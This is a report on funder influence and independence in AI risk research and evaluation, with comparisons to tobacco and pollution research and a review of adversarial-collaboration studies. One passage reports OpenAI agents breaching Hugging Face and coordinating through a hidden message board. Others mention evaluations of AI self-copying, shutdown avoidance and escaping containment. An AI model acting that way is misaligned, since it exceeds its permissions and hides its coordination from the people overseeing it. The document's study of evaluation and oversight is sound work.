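| Gujarat audits | The research team, at random | The audit rules | Not tested | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings |
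| Health Effects Institute | An independent committee | The institute, after consulting its payers | Yes | A separate review committee |
| Council for Tobacco Research | Outside scientists; lawyers for special projects | The council, in the industry's interest | Yes | No independent body with access to all the work |
| Center for Indoor Air Research | Outside scientists; company executives for special projects | The centre and its sponsors | Yes | No independent body with access to all the work |
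| MACH trial | Officials who favoured one team | Officials and scientists who were courting the companies | Yes, and one did | Nobody; the NIH stopped the trial early |
| Italian charge | Expert panels | The medicines agency | No | Journals' reviewers |
| British gambling levy | UK Research and Innovation | Public bodies | No | Too early to judge |

Both tobacco bodies had independent scientists choose the researchers for most of their grants, but kept a separate route for the projects that mattered most to the companies. A firewall therefore has to cover every grant, including those that a fund calls special or urgent.

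Funders did as much damage by choosing the research question as by controlling the researchers. The Council for Tobacco Research could pay honest scientists because few of them studied what cigarettes did to people. The MACH trial could have measured heart disease accurately and still misled drinkers about cancer. The Health Effects Institute's funders also advise it on what to study, but the companies among them have had to share that influence with a regulator that often disagreed with them.

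Funders' power to withdraw distinguishes the cases less clearly. The Health Effects Institute's sponsors could leave, yet it upheld findings that industry had challenged. Its governance may have made up for this weakness, or the companies may have valued a source of research that the EPA would also accept. Compulsory payment removes the threat of withdrawal, but Italy's experience suggests that it can leave research dependent on a government's timetable instead of on companies.

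The two best-documented successes both involved independent checking. In Gujarat, engineers went back to the same chimneys and drains, and Krewski's team went back to the original records on air pollution and deaths. Nobody had comparable access to all the work of the tobacco bodies until lawsuits and leaks exposed their files. But seven cases, chosen because they are well known, can't prove that checking caused the successes, and even in Gujarat it was introduced alongside other changes.

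A second evaluator could repeat a test of an AI model much as the Gujarat engineers repeated auditors' readings, but only if the company kept the tested version available.

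## Whether many funders give many independent opinions

The Health Effects Institute could publish findings that its car-making sponsors disliked partly because its other main funder, the EPA, wanted different results. Research organisations often seek similar protection by raising money from many donors, since no single donor can then easily threaten them. And if each donor's money biases research in a different direction, some of the errors should cancel out when readers combine the work of many experts.

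Having many funders can protect an organisation from any one funder's threat to withdraw without making its opinion more independent. An evaluator with ten like-minded donors could survive losing any one of them, but all ten might favour the same researchers and questions. Ten evaluators with one donor each might give readers ten different views, though each could have to close if its donor left.

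### What extra donors protect against

Nonprofits learned the danger of relying on one donor in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had promised grants to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has long worried about AI. Some groups had counted on money that never came, and others faced demands to return what they had received, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

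A donor's power to threaten a nonprofit depends on how much of the budget it supplies. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a nonprofit caps Coefficient's share at half its budget, each extra dollar from another donor lets it accept another dollar from Coefficient, which describes this as an implicit match. But if the other donor leaves, the nonprofit must also give up Coefficient's matching dollar or break its own rule, so a small donor can have twice the leverage that its grant suggests.

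Donors may also follow one another. Coefficient advises more than 20 people who give significant amounts to AI safety, so an organisation that lost Coefficient's confidence could lose several donors at once.

### How many opinions twenty experts are worth

A standard formula shows how far errors cancel. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, such as the probability of an AI accident. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the error in their average is then:

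σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were unrelated, the variance would be σ² divided by the number of experts. The group is therefore as accurate as this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty experts whose errors have a correlation r of 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent experts. Adding more experts would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2.

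Suppose instead that four unrelated funders each support five of the twenty experts. The correlation is still 0.5 between experts with the same funder, but 0 between experts with different funders. Each expert now shares errors with four others instead of nineteen, so the denominator falls to 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the twenty opinions count as about 6.7 independent ones.

If the four funders share a worldview, the correlation between experts with different funders might be 0.4. The denominator then rises to 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.4 = 9, and the twenty experts count as 2.2 independent opinions. Replacing one funder with four adds about a third of an independent opinion. The total would never exceed 2.5, however many such funders joined.

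Having several funders also helps less when they support unequal numbers of experts. If one of four unrelated funders supports 14 of the experts and the others support two each, a simple average of the experts' opinions is equivalent to 3.5 independent opinions, compared with 6.7 if the shares were equal. Readers who knew who had paid whom could give less weight to each of the 14 and raise the effective number to 5.9.

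A bias that all the experts share never averages out. In the table, each expert's estimate is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, and the last column adds a shared bias of 5 points. ("Typical error" is the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large errors.)

| Twenty experts | Effective number | Typical error of their average | Typical error with a shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 1.9 | 7.2 points | 8.8 points |
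| Four funders with a shared worldview | 2.2 | 6.7 points | 8.4 points |
| Four unrelated funders | 6.7 | 3.9 points | 6.3 points |
| No correlation between any errors | 20 | 2.2 points | 5.5 points |

Even a million experts with unrelated errors would still be about 5 points out.

These correlations are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI risk. Agreement between experts isn't enough to estimate them, since experts may agree because the evidence is strong. The formula uses the correlations between experts' errors, and nobody can calculate those errors until the outcome is known.

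### Why a new funder may back the same people

Holman and Bruner simulated a company that funded only scientists whose methods favoured its drug. When they added an independent funder that rewarded productivity, the bias got worse.

Each scientist starts out running between 50 and 100 trials per round, and a company grant adds 20. The independent funder supports anyone who runs more than 75. Half of all scientists would qualify without a company grant, but 90% of those with one qualify, because they only need to have started above 55. Scientists the company funds therefore tend to get two grants, which spreads their methods further. When the independent funder ignored the trials the company had paid for, the group settled on the better option significantly more often.

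Heart drug research, on which Holman and Bruner based their model, is a similar case. Many of the researchers whom drug companies funded also had grants from the US National Institutes of Health, but the field still came to rely on a misleading measure.

More funders can also give companies more results to publicise. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), a study of how propaganda spreads through scientific networks, points out that funding favourable methods increases the number of favourable results, which a company can selectively share with policymakers.

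A new donor to AI safety could easily repeat an earlier donor's choices. The new donor would probably look for teams with good publications, experienced staff and previous grants, and an earlier funder may have paid for all of these. Coefficient Giving offers to draw up a list of suitable grants for new donors and find opportunities to fund work jointly. This saves the new donor months of work and gives the recipients another source of income, but it doesn't add a second judgment about which researchers deserve support.

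Donors who make their own funding decisions can add an independent opinion. Coefficient admits that it was slow to act when advances in AI made technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that a separate fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been supporting such work.

Even without company money, scientists in Holman and Bruner's model were less likely to settle on the better option when their methods differed more, because some of the methods were misleading. Funders who back different methods help most when someone also checks which methods work.

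### Donor influence at think tanks with many donors

Think tanks, which produce research to influence policy, have relied on many donors for decades. In January 2025 the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, published a database of funding for 50 leading US think tanks. Over five years, foreign governments had given them more than $110 million and large defence contractors more than $34.7 million. Eighteen of the 50 revealed nothing about their donors, and only nine were fully transparent. A database like this does not show whether the money changed the research.

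Quincy's history shows that very different donors can still agree on the question that matters. It started in 2019 with about half a million dollars each from foundations backed by George Soros and Charles Koch, who usually support opposite sides in American politics but both wanted the United States to fight fewer wars.

A 2017 dispute at the think tank New America shows how one donor can matter even when there are many. Google, its executive chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999, according to the *New York Times*. That June, Barry Lynn, who led New America's work on monopolies, praised a European fine against Google. The newspaper reported that Schmidt had expressed displeasure to New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, who later told Lynn's team to leave.

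Slaughter denied that Google was responsible and said Lynn had been uncooperative. But in an email the year before, while New America was seeking more support from Google, she had warned him that he was putting other people's funding at risk. Even when an organisation can survive without a donor, some of its staff may depend on that donor for their jobs.

Donors have more influence over what an organisation studies when they restrict a grant to a particular purpose than when they let the organisation spend it as it likes. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank with many donors, charged the United Arab Emirates $250,000 for a private study of the rules on exporting military drones, according to leaked documents that *The Intercept* published. Having other donors did not make that study more independent.

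General grants let an organisation choose its own questions, but staff may still avoid offending a donor they hope will renew. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas found signs of this in a 2022 study of think tanks that work on nuclear weapons. Some of the grant managers and current and former think tank staff they interviewed described censoring themselves, though interviews can't establish how often this happens.

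The length of a grant also matters. Adan and colleagues studied organisations that evaluate AI for use in Africa and found that project grants could pay for good individual evaluations but not for a permanent team. None of the organisations had publicly documented all three of a permanent team, its own computing power and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's AI Safety Institute had the team and the mandate, but not the computing power. A general grant committed for several years in advance solves part of this problem, and the donor can't easily use it to punish an unwelcome finding halfway through.

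### Who pays to evaluate AI models

AI companies do most of the testing they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that companies publish about their models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same outside evaluators appeared in different companies' reports, and some received funding from companies whose models they helped evaluate.

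The outside evaluators' funding came from a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments. It was significantly more concentrated than if funders had been allocated by chance. This suggests that there were fewer independent opinions than outside evaluations, though it doesn't prove that the evaluations were biased. The study could trace only the ties that evaluators and funders had disclosed.

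FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and tests models for weaknesses, says in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that a diverse funding base helps it stay independent. It names five main supporters but doesn't say how much each gave, so outsiders can't tell whether it could afford to lose the largest.

The five are also less separate than they look. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. The other investors included Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook (Anthropic, 2021).

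| FAR.AI supporter | Connection to AI companies or to another supporter |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Most of its money comes from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, fund it |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn is its main funder |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Coefficient Giving has funded it |
| AI Safety Fund | AI companies contribute through the Frontier Model Forum |

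Three of the five therefore depend on people who invested in Anthropic in the same round, so the five are not all unrelated sources. Another investor in that round, Macroscopic Ventures (formerly the Center for Emerging Risk Research), also makes AI safety grants. These donors may still disagree about which research is useful, and any of them could replace some of the money if another left.

### Coefficient Giving's share

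Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, provide "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. It gives no percentage, but its figures allow a rough estimate of total funding in 2024. It put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security. That implies AI safety and security received $450 million to $750 million.

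In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its share was therefore between 22% and 37%, or more if the $168 million leaves out its grants for AI policy.

Coefficient's share is much higher among specialist AI safety funders alone. Its commitments rose to $351 million in 2025, about 70% of the combined total for it and seven other prominent funders. Some of the others' figures are guesses, and money that one funder passed to another may be counted twice.

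Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion this year. To make decisions faster, it now requires only one person besides the lead investigator to approve a typical grant. If those two people misjudge a line of research, the mistake could affect a large part of the field.

Most of the money Coefficient directs still comes from one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, of which over $200 million came from other donors. Good Ventures therefore provided about four-fifths.

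The couple and their grantmakers also have long-standing ties to AI companies. According to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025), the couple have moved an Anthropic stake worth $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. In 2017 their philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei (Fortune, 2025).

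The couple no longer gain personally if Anthropic prospers, because the shares are in a nonprofit vehicle, but the money available for their charitable work may still grow. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said Coefficient did not have the same personal stake as the companies in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

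Donations from Anthropic's employees could soon reduce Coefficient's share of the field's funding without making the field's opinions much more varied. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, points out that many of the groups monitoring Anthropic employ people who share its staff's worldview. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's staff could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company. A nonprofit with a thousand new donors could withstand losing any one of them, but if those donors took advice from the same few grantmakers, they would add few new opinions about what to fund.

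Outsiders will struggle to tell whether donors' interests affect a grantmaker's choices. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A grantmaker could also turn down a campaign because it doubted the campaign would work. Either way, fewer people who want to stop AI development would get funding.

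### Bak-Coleman's criticism of the AI Evaluator Forum

The AI Evaluator Forum began in December 2025 so that evaluators could agree on shared standards, according to Brundage and colleagues. In November 2026 Bak-Coleman argued that its twelve members are too closely connected to one another and to the industry to give the public twelve separate checks on AI companies.

Bak-Coleman's argument concerns careers as well as donors. Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI and worked at Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that supports AI safety. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, the evaluator that founded and chairs the forum. Bak-Coleman thinks the public will doubt a group of evaluators whose staff and money come from the same small network, whatever their intentions. He allows for exceptions, such as the Center for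 Democracy and Technology, and doesn't accuse Hedley or Dattani of acting improperly.

People involved in the forum then pointed Bak-Coleman to its AEF-1 standard. His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), lists what he saw as loopholes in it. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. He adds that no such standard can stop an evaluator from worrying about access to the next model.

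A defender of the forum could reply that the earlier comparison with BP and Shell is misleading. An oil company wants to hear that oil is safe. The philanthropies that fund many AI evaluators do so because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, so reassuring results could weaken their reason to give. Some of these donors also benefit if Anthropic does well, but their two interests conflict.

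These evaluators have also published findings that embarrass AI companies. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, a Redwood researcher and two from METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices and jointly described how the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient, while METR refuses money from AI companies. But their investigation of OpenAI doesn't show whether evaluators would be equally tough on Anthropic, in which several of the field's main donors have invested.

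Turning away every donor with ties to AI could also make things worse, because companies might then do even more of the testing themselves. Berger told Semafor that infrastructure such as Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and that government institutes had struggled to keep their staff.

The AI Evaluator Forum's proposals address part of the problem. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), says that evaluators working inside AI companies should control what they publish, and that AI companies should not own them, govern them or do other significant business with them. The letter also asks companies to use several evaluators with different viewpoints and let them explain where they disagree.

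These conditions protect better against pressure from companies than against a worldview that evaluators share. If the errors of twelve evaluators had a correlation of 0.5, the twelve would count as 1.8 independent opinions. Evaluators with the same outlook can still establish whether an AI agent left the system meant to contain it, because others can check the records. They are more likely to make the same mistake when they judge whether the risk of a catastrophe is acceptably low, because that judgment depends more on assumptions that nobody can yet test.

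## Whether opponents who work together come closer

Adversarial collaboration brings together experts with different outlooks. How close their views end up has depended largely on whether they could get data that both sides accepted as a fair test.

### How two researchers settled an argument about money

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. They used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey, which asked yes-or-no questions about people's feelings the day before. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth of the University of Pennsylvania found that happiness kept rising with income well beyond $200,000. His 33,391 participants, all employed American adults, rated their mood on a continuous scale when their phones prompted them.

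Kahneman and Killingsworth looked for an explanation together, with Barbara Mellers, the arbiter of the Linda experiments, as facilitator. They started by accepting both findings as valid (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023, *Income and emotional well-being*). Both could be true if extra income stopped helping an unhappy minority above some level but kept helping the happier majority. The team set that level at $100,000, to match the earlier threshold adjusted for inflation, and looked for the pattern in Killingsworth's data.

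Among the least happy 15% to 20% of people, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and then levelled off. For people in the middle of the happiness range, it kept rising steadily. Among the happiest people, it rose faster above $100,000, which nobody on the team had expected. These effects are small. The median person with a household income of $250,000 scored only about five points higher on a 100-point scale than the median person on $15,000.

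The team also worked out how each side had gone wrong. Kahneman and Deaton's questions could not distinguish happy people from very happy ones, because high earners' answers about positive feelings averaged 89% of the maximum score. Their survey had measured unhappiness, much as a dementia test detects confusion but can't show which healthy people are cleverest. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, which hid the opposite patterns at the two ends of the happiness scale.

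Conditions were unusually good because the opponents agreed on how to measure happiness and one of them already had the data. Killingsworth and colleagues admit that they were lucky to find such a close match between the two studies. Deaton did not take part and has not endorsed the conclusion. Mellers's own protocol puts the arbiter in charge of the data, but Killingsworth analysed the data himself. He has published the data so that others can check his work.

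### A test that neither side accepted as decisive

In 2018 the Cogitate Consortium began planning a test of two leading theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central role. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find this network mainly at the back of the brain.

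In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) studied 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 222 from outside the head and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of the other 34, who were epilepsy patients. Supporters of both theories helped write the predictions and agreed in advance what would count as a failure. Neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

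| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone sees? | At the back; adding the front should not help | At the front as well | Both areas revealed whether the image was a face or an object. Only the back reliably revealed which way a face was turned, and adding the front did not help |
| What happens while the image stays visible? | The back stays active throughout | The front reacts briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some sites at the back stayed active. The front reacted when the image appeared, but the predicted second reaction was missing |
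| Which areas synchronise? | Areas within the back, for as long as the image is visible | The front and the areas that recognise faces or objects, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory. An exploratory measure fitted the workspace theory better |

Both theories failed at least one test that their supporters had approved. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

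Each camp found reasons to keep its theory. Proponents of integrated information theory said the results supported their claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. They suggested that the synchrony might have gone undetected because only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas. Proponents of the workspace theory replied in *GNW theoretical framework* that the study had confirmed several of their predictions. They said the study could not test their most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because participants could clearly see every image.

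Both objections may be correct, but workspace supporters could have raised theirs before the scanning began, since they had endorsed a design that used only visible images. Opponents who agree on a test therefore also need to agree on how much of the theory a failed prediction would refute. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could revise their claims about brain areas and keep the mathematical or computational core.

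Critics outside the two camps were harsher. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who has developed his own theory, gave the paper a negative review for *Nature*. According to The New York Times (2025), he then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Lau told the newspaper that the results did not seem to have affected either theory. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who admired the study, said the best one could hope for was that "other people may change their minds".

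Seth's standard suits expert advice on AI risk, because ministers and voters act on the advice even if the experts never agree. By that standard, the consciousness study was useful because it gave outsiders a public list of failed predictions. The two camps have also kept working together. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), who include prominent supporters of both theories, set out further tests on monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. But the human study took seven years from planning to publication, and an AI model would be obsolete long before such a slow test was finished.

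### The Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of forecasting events in many fields, for a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had changed the other's views much, even though participants had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

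Some readers thought the tournament's participants had not spent enough time on AI or had not heard the best arguments. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The "concerned" group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The researchers expected each of them to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

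The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year. Participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each sceptic also had a video call with someone from the concerned group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when discussions became combative. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

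| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The two groups' median forecasts moved slightly closer, but most of the change came from the concerned group, and the sceptics' mean fell. Debate may not have caused much of this small shift. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the study began. Only one of the six clearly cited an argument about the risk itself, which concerned how often other species died out after humans arrived. The study had no comparison group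 that followed the news without debating, so it can't separate the effect of debate from that of the news.

### Why the best question closed so little of the gap

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would be answered by about 2030 and could change someone's forecast for 2100. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of the four most promising. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how worried they would be if it happened.

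One of the best questions for bringing the two groups closer was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Many sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them more. If years passed without one, the concerned group would worry less. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

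A made-up example helps explain why the figure is so low. Suppose a concerned expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. The concerned expert thinks evaluators have a 50% chance of making the finding, and would move to 28% if they made it and 22% if they did not. The sceptic thinks they have a 20% chance, and would move to 3% if they made it and 0.5% if they did not. Each person's two possible forecasts, weighted by how likely that person thinks the finding is, average out to their current forecast, as they must if the person is consistent.

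If evaluators make the finding, both people become more worried and the gap grows from 24 points to 25. If they don't, it shrinks to 21.5. Someone who gives the finding a 35% chance, midway between the two people's estimates, should expect a gap of about 22.7 points, roughly 5% smaller. The gap shrinks on average only because the two disagree about how likely the finding is. If both had given it the same chance and adjusted their forecasts consistently, they should have expected no change in the gap on average.

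Sceptics' low starting estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. The study asked about one question at a time, so several surprises together might change people's minds more than any single result.

### What the two groups disagreed about

Each side could explain why the other held its view. In a survey at the end, sceptics said that killing everyone would be hard, that many things would have to go wrong and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. Concerned participants gave nearly the same list when asked for the sceptics' best arguments. The sceptics knew that the other side worried about rapid progress, the difficulty of making AI behave as intended and companies' incentives to cut corners.

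This is good evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they had not listened to each other. It falls short of the standard in Clark and Tetlock's project, because the researchers compared the lists themselves and did not directly ask participants whether the other group had understood them. Some participants said, without being asked, that the other group had not understood them.

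The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. Sceptics gave a median estimate of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, for the chance that AI would cause at least one of several severe harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. One sceptic said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The thousand-year question covers a longer period and more kinds of harm than the original. The longer period probably matters more, because when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of people before 2100, a less extreme disaster than an existential catastrophe, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

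Much of the dispute was about speed. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

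The groups also differed over how far to trust an argument with many theoretical steps. A sceptic may think each step adds a chance of error, while a concerned participant may think waiting for a demonstration would leave too little time to respond. Testing a model can't settle that disagreement, though repeated demonstrations could make it matter less.

Another useful question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Relying on peers in this way is sensible if trusted colleagues would change their minds only after learning something important. But it also means that a group's members may all stay wrong, each waiting for the others to change their minds.

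### What the funder's role implies

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for the study. Its staff recommended or approved the experts on the concerned side and helped choose the sceptics' background reading. The reading included a series of essays by Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, who later commented on a draft of the report. Someone from Open Philanthropy was also among the experts who answered the sceptics' questions. Rosenberg and colleagues disclose all of this.

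The way participants were recruited may have created a selection effect in the concerned group. The sceptics qualified through forecasts they had made in the tournament, but the concerned group leaned towards people whom a funder, itself worried about AI, considered good advocates. Experts who worry about AI for other reasons might have proposed different questions. The study is therefore better evidence of how superforecasters disagree with one network of AI safety researchers than of how AI experts disagree in general.

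There is little sign that the funder got a result it wanted. If it hoped to win over the sceptics, it largely failed, since 80 hours of work, including reading that its staff had recommended, raised their median forecast by only 0.02 percentage points. Philip Tetlock, a co-author and co-founder of the Adversarial Collaboration Project, also had reason to hope for more convergence. But the study may have made the disagreement look more persistent than usual, because it deliberately left out people with forecasts in the middle.

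Money could also have influenced the participants. A safety researcher who relied on Open Philanthropy for grants might have hesitated to tell the researchers it had chosen that the danger was small. The report gives participants aliases, such as Gus and Blake, which may have helped them speak freely. But the aliases also keep readers from checking whether participants with financial ties to the funder or to AI companies were less willing to change their minds.

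### Later work by people who disagree about AI

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a version of the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The subtitle, which originally mentioned the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, now mentions only its "limits".

The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published answers to any of the study's 2030 questions. The question about METR may be hard to settle. A reader commenting on the institute's summary asked whether an AI system would qualify if its copies restarted one another after a shutdown, or only if it broke into secure computing clusters, which would take a team of human engineers. If the answer is ambiguous, each side could interpret it to suit its existing view, and the study would end much as the consciousness test did.

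In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is a reason to trust both groups' forecasts of AI's abilities less, but it may not change their views of catastrophe much, because participants in the 2023 study found that progress in many AI abilities was a weak crux.

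Two other groups have tried to find a shared test. In April 2025, one group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman after it automates AI research. The same month, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team calls the disagreement "paradigmatic" and lists three earlier debates between members of the two groups.

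In July 2025 people from both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together, then drafted a joint essay for the magazine Asterisk, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), lists 11 points of agreement. For example, the co-authors all thought that AI would soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, and that nobody had solved the problem of making AI reliably behave as people intend.

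They still disagreed about what high benchmark scores would mean. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that real-world obstacles would keep AI from replacing people in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* authors thought some benchmarks were good evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research. Their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can do ranged from 2030 to 2035.

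The essay's most practical result is that both groups wanted regular independent audits of frontier AI systems, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more government expertise. People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can therefore support the same checks on AI companies. But the essay describes what a few willing people already believed, and no experiment tested those beliefs.

The two groups said they were working on measurements that would show which future was arriving. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan launched CRUX, a project that tests AI agents on long, messy, real-world tasks, starting with building an iPhone app and publishing it in Apple's App Store. CRUX could supply useful evidence, but it is not the joint test the two groups described. Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) lists 17 authors for the first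 CRUX paper, none of whom wrote *AI 2027*.

The *AI 2027* team has also worked with other forecasters. Its AI Futures Project helped score predictions about AI progress in 2025, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes. Scoring forecasts every year reveals errors much sooner than waiting until 2100, but accurate forecasts of benchmark scores don't prove that someone is right about catastrophe.

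### Whether failure to converge counts against the method

The AI risk study completed only the first part of an adversarial collaboration. Its participants defined their disagreement and chose questions to test it, but most of the answers were years away. Kahneman and Killingsworth had the relevant data before they started, whereas the AI participants had little new evidence apart from the news. Their failure to converge therefore counts against discussion as a way to settle disputes about AI risk, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if they ran a test and got a result.

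Agreement would be a poor measure of success. People can move closer out of politeness or because they are outnumbered. They can also agree and be wrong, as when the superforecasters and experts both expected AI to take until at least 2030 to win a gold medal in mathematics.

Defenders of the method can argue, with some justification, that its purpose is to expose bias and that biased experts are the ones who will refuse to change their minds. If an expert says in advance what would change their mind, then ignores it when it happens, outsiders have a reason to doubt that expert's judgment. Readers can compare the consciousness researchers' predictions with their later reactions, and in 2030 they could do the same with the AI participants' conditional forecasts.

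Failure to agree does not necessarily expose bias. An honest expert may also keep their view because the test was badly worded or because other evidence pointed the other way. The Forecasting Research Institute's study did not establish that anyone was biased, and it leaves open how much of the disagreement came from reasoning, worldview or motives unrelated to the truth.

A future study of conflicts of interest would have to record each participant's funding and compare it with how they responded to the results. With only 22 people, any pattern could easily be due to chance, so a convincing answer would need many more participants. Publishing the funding details of such a small group might also reveal who they were, but an arbiter could keep the details private and report only the comparison.

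## Which remedies could work for AI risk

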